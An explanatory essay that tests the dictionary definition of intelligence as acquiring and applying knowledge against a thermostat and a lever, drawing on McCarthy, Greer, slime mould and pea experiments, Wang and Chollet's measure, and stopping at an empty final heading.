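# Intelligence as the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge, and whether everything that acts is intelligent

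## The definition and its two test cases

People ascribe intelligence to one another, to animals and to some machines, but they have never agreed on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. One of the shortest comes from the fourth edition of *The American Heritage Dictionary*, published in 2000: "The capacity to acquire and apply knowledge." This definition doesn't restrict intelligence to people, brains or living things, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants a single word for what a child, a crow and a computer program have in common. But a thermostat takes in the temperature of a room and switches a furnace, and a lever takes in a push and lifts a stone. If taking something in is acquiring knowledge, and doing something as a result is applying it, then both devices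 are intelligent, and so is nearly everything else that acts. Most people would deny that the lever is intelligent, and many would deny that the thermostat is, but it is harder than it looks to justify either denial.

### The wording and its relatives

The *Compact Oxford English Dictionary* of 2006, also quoted in Legg and Hutter's collection, has almost the same definition, "The ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills." Adding "skills" widens it slightly, since a person can have a skill, such as keeping a bicycle upright, without being able to state any facts about it. Both wordings count here as the acquire-and-apply definition.

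Psychologists had offered similar definitions much earlier. V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and W. F. Dearborn defined it as "The capacity to learn or to profit by experience". The University of Illinois teaching page *Definitions of Intelligence* dates both to 1921. Henmon's definition would include a library, which holds a great deal of knowledge. Legg and Hutter discuss the library example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and conclude that knowledge is not enough unless something can use it effectively for a purpose. The word "apply" in the later dictionary definitions excludes libraries, because a library does nothing with its books.

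The definition spread quickly. An early Wikipedia entry, which survives in Wikipedia 10K Redux's *IntelliGence*, carried it word for word, and the contributor who added it liked that it covered the idea of "learning how to learn". Dictionary definitions have since changed. The fifth edition of *American Heritage*, which Wordnik reprints, has "The ability to acquire, understand, and use knowledge", and the addition of "understand" might be enough to exclude both the thermostat and the lever. The entry for *intelligence* in the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary requires learning, understanding and logical thought. Merriam-Webster's *intelligence* entry includes applying knowledge "to manipulate one's environment", and lists a separate sense for machines, the ability to perform computer functions.

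It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on any of these. Lexicographers write for readers who already know roughly what a word applies to, and a definition that serves those readers well may still give strange results when applied to every object in a house. But those results are useful because they show which parts of the ordinary idea the definition leaves out.

### How a thermostat works

The thermostat meant here is the old mechanical kind, which works by means of a strip of two metals, usually brass and steel. Brass expands more than steel as it warms. Nave, in *Bimetallic Strips*, gives typical figures of 19 parts per million per degree Celsius for brass and 13 for steel. So if a strip 10 cm long warms by 5 °C, its brass side grows by 9.5 thousandths of a millimetre and its steel side by 6.5. The two sides are joined face to face and cannot slide past each other, so the strip curls.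 The difference in length is only 3 thousandths of a millimetre, but in a strip half a millimetre thick it moves the free end by a little under half a millimetre, about 150 times as far. UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip* points out that this magnification makes the strip useful in thermostats.

When the room cools on a cold evening, the brass shrinks more than the other metal, and the strip bends towards the brass side until, according to Indiana Public Media, it touches an electrical contact. That closes a circuit and starts the furnace. The furnace puts heat into the house faster than the walls let it out, so the air warms and the strip straightens. When the strip pulls away from the contact, the circuit opens and the furnace stops. The house then cools and the cycle repeats. A person chooses the temperature, which engineers call the set point, with a dial that shifts the fixed end of the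 strip. Many thermostats also contain a small wire, the anticipator, that warms the strip slightly above room temperature while the furnace runs, so that the furnace stops slightly early and the room does not overshoot.

The strip in a thermostat responds only to its own temperature. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, describes how one of its writers put new ovens against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the heat from the oven warms the thermostat, the heating shuts off, and his study gets cold.

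The furnace warms the air, the air warms the strip, and the strip stops the furnace. This is feedback, because the system senses the result of its action and that result alters its next action. Engineers call such an arrangement a closed loop. Control is open-loop when the controller does not measure what it controls.

The Pearson chapter quantifies the benefit of the feedback loop with a simplified model of a car's cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade subtracts 5 mph. An open-loop controller with a target of 65 mph keeps the throttle at 6.5 degrees, so the car slows to 60 mph on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle in degrees to ten times the shortfall in mph. With this controller, the car goes only about 0.05 mph slower on the same hill than on a flat road. However, there is a small permanent error, because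 the controller would apply no throttle if there were no shortfall. On a flat road, the car settles at about 64.4 mph.

### How a lever works

A lever is a stiff bar on a pivot. Suppose that a 100 kg stone rests on the short arm, 0.5 m from the pivot, and that somebody pushes down on the long arm, 2 m from it. The stone weighs about 981 newtons (100 kg × 9.81 m/s²). The turning effect of a force is the force times its distance from the pivot, so leaving aside the weight of the bar, the two sides balance when

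push × 2 m = 981 N × 0.5 m,

which gives a push of about 245 N, roughly the weight of 25 kg. With any more than that the stone goes up. The bar supplies no energy of its own: to raise the stone by 10 cm the person has to press the long end down by 40.

From the outside, the lever resembles the thermostat because both turn a graded input into a yes-or-no output at a threshold. The stone stays where it is at any push below 245 N and rises above that. But only the thermostat adjusts when conditions change. If someone opens a window, it runs the furnace for longer. If someone puts a second stone on top of the first, the push that used to be enough fails, and the lever can't compensate because it has no feedback. A person using the lever can watch the stone and push harder, so the person and lever together do have feedback.

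This depends on a fairly strict sense of "feedback." FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of dynamical systems that each influence the other. The lever could arguably meet that definition, because the stone presses back on the bar, but it has nothing to compare the result with. In the thermostat, the gap between strip and contact amounts to a comparison of the measured temperature with the set point, and the next action depends on that comparison.

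Neither device learns, if learning is a lasting change that experience brings about in how a system responds to the same input. This is obvious for the lever. The thermostat does keep a trace of its recent past. It starts the furnace a little below the set point and stops it a little above, so at the set point the furnace may be running or idle, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. But the next switch overwrites that trace, and after thirty winters the thermostat responds to a cold evening exactly as it did in the first. Turning the dial doesn't change this, because a new setting is a new input. The Pearson chapter describes some newer thermostats that use a motion detector to work out from the household's habits which temperature to hold at which hour, and those do learn. They aren't useful as a test case, because almost any account of intelligence could count them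 as minimally intelligent.

### What "acquire" and "apply" can mean

Whether the two devices meet the acquire-and-apply definition depends on how one reads its verbs, and each verb is looser than it seems.

To acquire knowledge most naturally means to learn it over time. Dearborn described it this way, and 12 of the 18 definitions by groups and reference works in Legg and Hutter's collection use the word "learn" or "learning". But one can also acquire knowledge by sensing something in the moment. A person who glances at a clock acquires the time, and may have forgotten it a minute later. On the loosest reading, a system acquires knowledge by having it built in. Temple University's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online text by the AI researcher Pei Wang, describes systems in which innate links connect goals to actions and experience has little effect on those links. Wang calls these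 systems instinctive and does not consider them intelligent for that reason. He counts most animals and conventional computers among them.

"Apply" has a stricter and a looser reading too. On the stricter reading, to apply knowledge is to use it for a goal. A medical dictionary reprinted on DOGOnews' *intelligence* page ends the acquire-and-apply definition with "especially toward a purposeful goal". The word "especially" leaves room for knowledge that a system applies toward no particular goal. On that looser reading, a system applies its knowledge whenever one of its internal states causes an output. The table shows which device passes under each pairing.

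| Reading of "acquire" | "Apply" as use for a goal | "Apply" as a state causing an output |
|---|---|---|
| Learn over time | Neither | Neither |
| Sense at this moment | Thermostat | Thermostat and lever |
| Have built in | Thermostat | Thermostat and lever |

Some of these passes are generous. The thermostat has a goal only if holding a set point that a person picked counts as having one. The lever senses only if the strain a push causes in the bar counts as sensing, and it has little built in beyond the four-to-one ratio of its arms.

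In the table, only "apply" separates the thermostat from the lever. If "acquire" means learning, it excludes both devices, and the looser readings include both. So a person who finds the thermostat a fair borderline case and the lever ridiculous is probably thinking about goals, whatever they may say about knowledge.

### From the definition to everything that acts

The bottom right-hand corner of the table is where the definition runs away. Take a system to be any bounded thing with inputs from its surroundings and outputs to them. The inclusive view is that every system which turns an input into an action is intelligent to some degree, and the argument for it is short:

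- Premise 1: Intelligence is the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge.
- Premise 2: When an input sets a state in a system, and that state then shapes an output, the system has acquired knowledge and applied it.
- Conclusion: Every system that produces actions is intelligent.

The argument also assumes that there is always some state between input and action. This seems harmless, since the push strains the bar before the bar moves the stone, and it is hard to think of a physical device with nothing in between. A more serious worry is that the words may change meaning between the premises. Premise 1 sounds like common sense if "acquire" means learning and "apply" means using knowledge for a goal. Premise 2 needs the loosest reading of "apply" and a reading of "acquire" that doesn't require learning. If the meanings change, the conclusion does not follow. A defender can fix this by reading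 both premises loosely, but then the dictionary no longer supports premise 1, because it is doubtful that its editors meant anything so weak.

Even if the argument's terms keep the same meaning throughout, one can dispute either of its two premises or accept its conclusion. In *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence*, Itoh (2025) comes close to accepting it, using a definition that doesn't mention knowledge. He defines an intelligence as anything with structures that take in information or matter, process it and output it. He sees that a pile of sand then qualifies, since wind enters it, the grains rearrange themselves and some sand comes out. He calls this a flaw but accepts it because nobody trying to build an intelligence would bother with a sand pile. That is a reasonable position for an engineer, but it doesn't settle whether the sand pile is intelligent.

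Others change premise 1. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, keeps the general shape of the dictionary definition but defines intelligence as an adaptive system's capacity to "acquire, compress, and deploy useful internal structure" within limits of energy, time and memory. The word "useful" is meant to exclude crystals, hurricanes and flames, which build or maintain order without getting better at predicting or controlling what is relevant to them. A thermostat is harder to classify under this definition. Djordjevic expects a purely reactive controller to perform adequately in its narrow niche but score low across a wider range of environments.

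One of Djordjevic's own examples also counts against premise 2. An agent observes two bits, the answers to two yes-or-no questions for which yes and no are equally likely. One answer determines which action will keep the agent safe, and the other is irrelevant. Suppose the agent stores only the irrelevant answer and acts on it. An input has set its state and the state has shaped its output, so by premise 2, it has acquired and applied knowledge. Yet it chooses the right action half the time, no better than guessing, and Djordjevic puts its useful structure at zero bits, compared with one bit for an agent that stores the relevant answer.

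The thermostat came into this debate through John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) discusses his example alongside a definition of intelligence as the ability to "gain and apply knowledge and skills". It reports that he thought the device intelligent, though he claimed that it had beliefs. In the blog post *Does a Thermostat Think?*, Callahan (2012) compares the thermostat with a forklift, a case similar to the lever. He writes that hardly anyone would say a forklift knows how to lift heavy things because it lifts more than a person can, except perhaps a panpsychist, someone who holds that mind is present throughout nature. He leaves open whether a thermostat thinks, but argues that a steady room temperature cannot settle the question, any more than a raised pallet can for a forklift. This is an objection to premise 2 and does not challenge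 the dictionary definition, but anyone who makes it must explain what a state needs, besides a cause and an effect, to count as knowledge.

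## The case for counting everything that acts

The best defence of the inclusive view starts with things that everybody calls intelligent. *Is Intelligence Artificial?* (Greer, 2014) begins with the fact that a human brain consists of the same kinds of atoms as everything else, and argues that if intelligence needs no magic ingredient, the concept might apply to every natural object. One could also arrange systems in a row from a brain through a dog, a fly, a single cell and a thermostat to a lever, with so many cases in between that each differs only slightly from the next. Anyone who thinks that intelligence begins at some point in the row has to explain why the next system down, which is almost the same, has none. A defender of the inclusive view doesn't have to explain this, because they hold that every system in the row has some degree of intelligence, just as a snowflake and a mountain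 both have mass.

This case depends mainly on the claim that there is no obvious threshold, and Wolfram gives some support for that claim in *A New Kind of Science*. He considers several abilities that might mark off true intelligence, such as learning and remembering, adapting to complex situations, and handling abstract representations. He concludes that each turns up in systems that nobody would call intelligent. For example, memory needs only a structure that forms in response to input, lasts a long time and affects what the system does later. A fluid that carves a pattern into a solid surface meets that standard, and so does a lever bent by too heavy a stone. But Wolfram doesn't conclude that everything is intelligent. He guesses that intelligence has no general definition, and that any workable definition will depend on details of human intelligence.

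The other two steps are weaker than they seem. If everything is made of the same materials, intelligence can't depend on a special ingredient, but it could still depend on how the materials are arranged. Radio parts, for example, pick up broadcasts only when they are assembled into a radio. And even if intelligence comes in degrees, some things could have none, just as a stone has no money even though there is no exact sum at which a person becomes rich. So the defender still has to show that the lever has a little intelligence rather than none, which requires explaining what the amount measures.

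### McCarthy's thermostat

The best-known attempt to find something mental in a simple device is about beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) gives two tests for saying that a machine believes or wants something. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. McCarthy thinks that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, because engineers understand thermostats without mentioning beliefs. He uses the example because its simplicity makes clear what the ascription involves, and he admits that he also means it as a provocation.

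McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set point and on when it is a degree below. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, each corresponding to a state of the device: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, about the weather or about its own beliefs. It doesn't need to understand "too cold", because those words belong to the language of the person describing it. If the thermometer might be wrong, he would give the thermostat a belief about the temperature and perhaps another about what it should be.

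McCarthy limits which beliefs people can ascribe to a system, and he judges a whole set of beliefs at once. A good set is as consistent as possible, changes sensibly as information comes in, and explains the system's behaviour as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. If a smaller set explains as much as a larger one, he prefers the smaller. He therefore ascribes no beliefs to a stone that neither changes nor behaves. Complexity is not the test, since he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

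McCarthy doesn't discuss levers, but his criteria count against ascribing beliefs to them. Suppose a lever believes somebody is pushing hard enough and wants the stone to be up. When the person eases off, the lever lets the stone down as readily as it raised it, which is odd for something with that goal. Without the goal, the belief adds nothing to what the balance of forces already explains. One could say the same of a single thermostat. However, McCarthy points out that different thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways, and the same three beliefs fit them all. The balance of forces already applies to all levers, so ascribing beliefs to them would not add any generality.

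Beliefs become more useful with more complicated machines. McCarthy imagines a computer program for which people have the complete code, so that they could in principle predict everything it does by simulating it. He gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway:

- People usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what they do know about it.
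- A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or may need facts about the surroundings that nobody has. A prediction from beliefs may not need a computer at all.
- Beliefs may support general conclusions about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find.
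- A difference in beliefs may be the best way to express how one program differs from another.

Thinking in terms of beliefs gave McCarthy a short list of places to look for a fault in his own heating system. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was the case; the downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck.

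McCarthy acknowledges that all six reasons concern limits on what people can observe or work out. They justify a way of describing machines, but they don't show that a thermostat has a small amount of whatever a brain has in abundance. He also doesn't call the thermostat intelligent. He ascribes mental qualities one at a time to avoid bundling them into a single concept of mind, and he writes that most machines that can solve problems seem to have beliefs. It doesn't follow that whatever has beliefs can solve problems. *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* overlooks this distinction when it reports that he thought the thermostat was intelligent. The philosopher John Searle denied that the thermostat even has beliefs.

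### Behaving correctly

Greer does ascribe intelligence itself to simple things. He defines an entity as intelligent "if it behaves correctly, inside of the model for which it is defined". The model is roughly a description of how a thing of that kind should behave in given circumstances. He starts from dictionary definitions much like the acquire-and-apply definition. He argues that people learn and reason in order to do something, so correct learning and reasoning result in correct behaviour, and that everything behaves in some way.

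Greer's first example is an if-then-else statement, the instruction in a computer program that performs one action if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. A programmer could write the thermostat's policy this way: if the room is below 20 °C, run the furnace, else stop it. The programmer has fixed the choice in advance, but Greer holds that the statement still makes a decision about the data it receives, and is intelligent if that decision is correct. It would be unintelligent if judged as a human brain. In the same way, a computer memory is intelligent at storing and retrieving information but not at making tea. A working thermostat and a sound lever both easily count as intelligent by this standard.

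Greer then considers a rock thrown into a lake. The rock should sink. If it floated, its behaviour would be incorrect and therefore unintelligent for a rock, unless people recognised a new kind of rock, such as pumice, for which floating is correct.

The problem with this is that a rock can never fail. A thermostat can behave incorrectly because somebody wants it to keep the house warm. If its contact corrodes and the house goes cold, the owner can reasonably call it faulty. Nobody needs a rock to sink, so when one floats, people correct their description of the rock. "Correct" then means only that the rock follows the laws of physics, which everything does, including the corroded thermostat. Greer's definition distinguishes success from failure only when a purpose sets the standard, and the lever's purpose belongs entirely to the person who wants the stone raised.

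Greer already suggested in 2014 that intention would have to be a further condition, applying only to living things. The version published in 2026 ends with a much narrower definition, which also requires an intelligent entity to keep behaving correctly in competing environments, be aware of success and failure, succeed with minimum effort, and be able to adapt after failure. The rock and the lever clearly don't meet this definition. The thermostat probably doesn't either, because if the furnace runs out of fuel, the strip stays against its contact and keeps signaling for heat indefinitely.

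### Control of energy

On another, narrower graded view, intelligence is the adaptive control of energy through information. A system's intelligence depends on how well it uses information and feedback to direct energy towards a goal, while maintaining itself or the goal and keeping its future options open. Every action uses energy, but using more of it doesn't make a system more intelligent, so a bomb isn't more intelligent than a chess player. A battery doesn't qualify because it stores energy without directing it, and a fire doesn't because it spreads by using up what it could have burned later. A thermostat has a little intelligence because it senses the effect of the furnace and adjusts the use of fuel, but it controls only one thing. A plant controls many more, including the direction of its growth, the water it loses through its leaves and when it flowers.

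This view excludes the lever because it has no feedback. It can also explain why anyone would want to include the lever. How well a system directs energy is separate from how much energy it can direct. Somebody with a lever can move a stone they couldn't move by hand, but they are no better at deciding where it should go.

The requirement to keep options open causes a problem, though, because a thermostat will burn the last of the oil on a mild evening and leave none for a freezing night. If that requirement excludes the fire, it should exclude the thermostat as well. The thermostat qualifies because it uses feedback, and the talk of energy adds little in this case.

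### A cell that anticipates

The imaginary row of systems would be more convincing if real organisms filled the gap between animals and simple devices. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is the usual example. In the form biologists most often study, it is one very large cell, a network of tubes that crawls about a centimetre an hour. It has no brain or neurons.

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth's *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000) showed that the cell can find the shortest route between two points in a maze. According to the same team's *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), the cell begins as a sheet that fills the whole maze, with food at two places. The parts in dead ends shrink until a single tube remains along the shortest route. This is simpler than exploring the maze and working out the answer, and interacting rhythms within the cell may be enough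 to explain it.

The maze result is awkward support for the inclusive view. Soap films also find a minimum, settling into shapes with the least possible area, and Wolfram mentions that a fluid flowing round an obstacle minimises the energy it dissipates. If finding a minimum is enough for intelligence, the soap film is intelligent too. A critic will conclude that the maze doesn't test for intelligence. It certainly doesn't test for learning, because the cell doesn't have to improve between attempts to solve it.

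Later experiments did test whether the cell's history affects its behaviour. Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, let pieces of slime mould crawl along a narrow lane in warm, humid air (26 °C and 90% humidity). Three times, at regular intervals, they made the air cooler and drier (23 °C and 60% humidity) for ten minutes. The cells slowed down each time. The air then stayed warm and humid, but many of the cells slowed down again when the next cool, dry period would have come.

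In 121 runs with pulses an hour apart, 40% of the cells did not slow down at the expected time, while 30% did so once, 20% twice and 10% three times. A cell that reached its lowest speed even slightly early or late counted as a failure. Intervals from 30 to 90 minutes gave broadly similar results. The experimenters also waited until the rhythm had died away and then gave a single pulse, and some cells began to slow down at the old interval again. This happened only with the one-hour interval and not with 40 or 80 minutes, so Saigusa and colleagues leave open whether the cells can recall anything.

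They also propose a mechanism. Suppose that the cell contains many chemical oscillators, each with its own natural frequency ω. Let θ be how far an oscillator has got through its cycle, from 0 to 1. The cell moves fastest when its oscillators are near 0 and slowest when they are near ½. Each oscillator follows the equation

dθ/dt = ω + εH sin(2πθ) + noise,

where H is 1 during a cold, dry pulse and 0 otherwise, and ε is the strength of the pulse's effect. The sine term is positive in the first half of the cycle and negative in the second, so a pulse pushes every oscillator towards ½. An oscillator with a period of about an hour is back at the same point when the next hourly pulse arrives, and gets another push in the same direction. After three pulses the one-hour oscillators are in step. They reach ½ together an hour later, and the cell slows down although nothing has happened outside it.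 They then gradually drift apart because their periods aren't quite equal.

Such a simple mechanism suggests that anticipation doesn't require a living thing. *Memristive model of amoeba's learning* (2008) models the same behaviour with a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. In *Cognition without neurons*, Bruna and Gyllingberg (2025) simulate a network of simple nodes that regulate their own energy. The network keeps repeating the rhythm of a periodic signal after the signal stops, without having been trained to do so. A defender of the inclusive view can fairly take this as evidence that life marks no sharp boundary. But each of these systems keeps a trace of the timing of earlier events, which the thermostat and the lever do not.

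The slime mould can also get used to things, which psychologists call habituation. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, put food at the far end of a jelly bridge containing quinine, a bitter substance that slime moulds avoid. The cells gradually lost their aversion over five days, according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*. Cells that were used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. A cell that was merely tired, or whose senses had dulled in general, should have responded less to both. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* confirms the effect with quinine after four days of training, so the evidence comes from more than one laboratory.

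The memory may be crude. According to *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, a report from France's national research centre (CNRS), slime moulds that had grown used to salt had absorbed some of it and kept it while dormant. They could stay used to salt for up to a month. If the stored salt is the memory, it is not very different from the groove that a fluid cuts in a solid. But it changes how the cell responds to salt and helps it reach food. Bending a lever also changes how it responds to the next push, but usually makes it work less well.

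### Can peas learn?

The evidence from plants is much weaker. The best-known experiment is by Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, who adapted Pavlov's method of teaching dogs to expect food at a signal. They grew pea seedlings in the dark inside Y-shaped tubes. Peas grow towards blue light, but before training, a breeze from a fan doesn't affect which way they grow. In each training session the fan blew alone for an hour, then together with a blue light for half an hour, and then the light stayed on alone for another half hour. For some seedlings the light came from the same arm of the Y as the breeze, and for others from the opposite arm. The seedlings had three sessions a day for three days, and the light changed sides from time to time so that only the fan predicted where the light would be.

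On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The experimenters placed the fan so that, based on the training, it signalled light in the arm opposite the last light. Of the seedlings trained with the fan and light on the same side, 62% grew towards the fan. Of those trained with the two on opposite sides, 69% grew away from it. All 19 control seedlings, which got no fan that day, grew towards the last light.

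Those percentages correspond to 8 of 13 seedlings and 9 of 13, or 17 of 26 in total. Tossing a coin 26 times would give at least 17 heads about once in twelve attempts, so the case for learning depends heavily on the controls. Seventeen exceptions are remarkable if untrained growth always follows the last light, but much less so if it doesn't, or if the fan simply disturbs growth towards light and makes the direction random.

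Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and a scorer who did not know each plant's treatment. Where the fan and light had shared an arm, he compared 61 trained plants with 60 controls. Where they had been on opposite arms, he compared 42 with 40. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.335 and p = 0.387). His controls grew towards the last light only slightly more often than away from it. The replication had flaws of its own. Markel used a different variety of pea, and he had to exclude about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

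Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel hadn't tested learning. Pavlov's method needs a stimulus that reliably produces a response, and light didn't do so in Markel's set-up. They suspected that light had leaked between tubes that stood too close together. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, compared images of the two growth chambers and concluded that each plant got most of its light from its own lamp. He was also surprised that an hour of light had determined which way every control plant grew in the original study, since experiments on growth towards light normally use longer exposures. He doesn't claim to have shown that peas cannot learn. But the original result is small and the one attempt to repeat it failed, so it is weak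 evidence that peas can learn.

Two newer studies claim positive results. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, exposed mimosa plants to a repeating pattern of two days with light and one without. Over 15 days the plants came to move more in the dark hours before light was due, and less on mornings when it wasn't. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that tomato plants associated ultrasound with drought, judging by which genes became active. Independent replication matters in both cases. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review of earlier attempts to condition plants, most of them from the 1960s. Some had positive results, but nobody had replicated any of them.

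### From the slime mould to the lever

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argues that minds lie on a continuum with no sharp lower boundary. He suggests placing a system on it according to what it takes to change the system's behaviour. Somebody has to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does. A thermostat needs only a new set point, and then controls the temperature itself. A dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to a good argument. Experimenters can test which methods work, which gives the continuum some practical content. A system's position is also provisional, since nobody would have tried to train a slime mould before suspecting that it could learn. The lever belongs near the clock, because somebody who wants it to lift a heavier stone with the same push has to move the pivot or fit a longer bar.

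Many plant biologists resist this way of thinking. In 2019 Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued that plants neither have nor need consciousness, since they lack anything like the complex brains that consciousness seems to require. Levin or Greer could accept this claim about consciousness and still call plants intelligent. The review *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* suggests that the disputes are mostly about interpretation. Biologists agree, for instance, that when something wounds a leaf, signals spread through the plant and set off defences in distant parts, but they disagree about whether to call this cognition. The review seems right about wound signals but not about the peas, because researchers still disagree about what the pea plants do.

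If anticipating an event or getting used to a harmless substance is a sign of intelligence, the slime mould experiments show that intelligence doesn't require a nervous system, which is one obvious place to draw the line. That makes a continuum from brains to simple devices more plausible, at least as far as some organisms simpler than animals.

The slime mould experiments don't support counting a lever as intelligent. They are impressive because a cell unaffected by its history would have behaved differently, and in ordinary use a lever is unaffected by its history. If somebody pressed a lever three times at hourly intervals and then stopped, nothing would happen at the fourth hour. Similarly, a thermostat exposed to three cold draughts would respond to each one but wouldn't act in advance of a fourth. By the standard that makes the slime mould interesting, neither device has any intelligence.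 A defender can reply that responding to an input at all is the lowest degree of intelligence and that learning is a higher one, but the experiments give no new reason to believe this.

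## The case for requiring learning

Pei Wang and another AI researcher, François Chollet, hold that an intelligent system must change with experience, as the slime mould did. For them, acquiring knowledge means learning it, so a system whose responses never change isn't intelligent, however well it works. By this standard, a thermostat that has kept a house at 20 °C for thirty years has shown no intelligence.

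The main argument for requiring learning is that skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess. Somebody who plays well must have learned to, and a person who can learn chess can probably learn much else. The same inference fails for a chess program because its programmers may have supplied the skill, in which case it reflects their intelligence. Wang makes a similar point about IQ in his online text at Temple University. People start life with roughly similar abilities, so what they can do at a given age is a fair guide to how well they learn. This doesn't hold for a computer's abilities, because engineers can give it almost any ability from the start, whatever it could learn.

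### Wang on instinct and intelligence

Wang distinguishes intelligent systems from instinctive ones, which always give the same solution to the same problem. An intelligent system may give a different solution when the problem comes up again, because it takes into account what has happened since. He defines intelligence as a system's ability "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources", and describes it as the experience-driven form of adaptation.

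"Insufficient" here means that the system has limited memory and processing power, has to cope with information that nobody prepared it for, and has to act before time runs out. A system that already had all the knowledge and time it needed would not need to adapt. The thermostat doesn't have all the knowledge it needs, but it operates as if it did. The one behind the oven wall will keep letting the study get cold when somebody cooks dinner in winter, however many times it has happened before.

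A system can adapt without succeeding. Wang's test is whether it would achieve its goal if the future resembled its past, so a learner doesn't become less intelligent when a random change makes it fail. An intelligent system can also be less capable than an instinctive one. For example, a child learning to multiply is much worse at it than a pocket calculator.

Wang defines knowledge broadly. In its simplest form, according to Temple University's text, knowledge is a link from a goal to an action that achieves it. If a cold room reliably makes the thermostat run the furnace, the thermostat in this sense knows that running the furnace will warm the room. Wang can therefore accept that the thermostat has and applies knowledge but deny that it is intelligent, because it never gains more knowledge from experience. The lever probably lacks even this simple knowledge, because Wang ascribes a goal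 to a system only when changes in its surroundings don't fully explain its own changes, and the push and the load fully explain what a lever does.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet's version is a formula. It measures how efficiently a system turns what it already has, and what it then experiences, into skill at tasks it wasn't ready for. With the subscripts left out, the version for a fixed standard of success is

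intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E)].

Most of the terms depend on the length of a computer program. Take the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and call its length L. Then:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that whoever applies the measure places on solving it.
- P, for priors, is the fraction of L that the system already contains before training.
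- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, again as a fraction of L. Repeating something the system has already absorbed adds nothing. A slow learner builds up a larger E, because the same information stays new to it for longer.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the fraction of L still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.
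- Σ p means adding up over the courses of training that end in success, each weighted by its probability p, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score.

Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of these, and Chollet gives a small example. A program has to label numbers as true or false. Its training examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The shortest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true, but −0.1 turns out to be true as well. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got this right, but that program is longer. A task is difficult in this sense to the extent that the simplest rule fitting the training examples fails on new ones.

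Suppose L is 100 bits, a learner starts with 20 of them, and its starting state and the simplest summary of the training examples together leave 40 bits missing. Then P is 0.2 and GD is 0.4. A learner that absorbs every useful bit the first time has to receive the other 80, so E is 0.8 and the fraction at the end of the formula is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. A learner that absorbs only half the useful bits in each example has to receive 160, so E is 1.6 and the fraction is 0.4 / 1.8, or about 0.22. Both end up equally skilled, but the first scores nearly twice as high.

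The thermostat's task is to keep the room near 20 °C, and the shortest program that does this runs the furnace below 20 °C and stops it otherwise. The thermostat leaves the factory with that rule, so P is 1. Nothing that happens in the room adds to the rule, so E is 0. The rule is already complete, so GD is also 0, and the fraction is 0 / (1 + 0) = 0. Chollet says only that a system that can already do a task would score poorly, but the formula gives zero or nearly zero. The lever gets the same result for lifting stones. Neither device can reach the required skill at anything else, so other tasks don't raise the average.

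A more accurate thermostat would also score zero, and so would a chess program that played perfectly from rules its programmers wrote. Chollet would call all of these skill programs, meaning the output of an intelligent process rather than the process itself. This contradicts the inclusive view, on which a thermostat has a little intelligence and a better controller presumably has more.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task. The weights ω are also a matter of choice. Chollet intends his definition mainly as a guide for building and testing AI, and he doesn't present it as the only correct one.

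### Games without instructions

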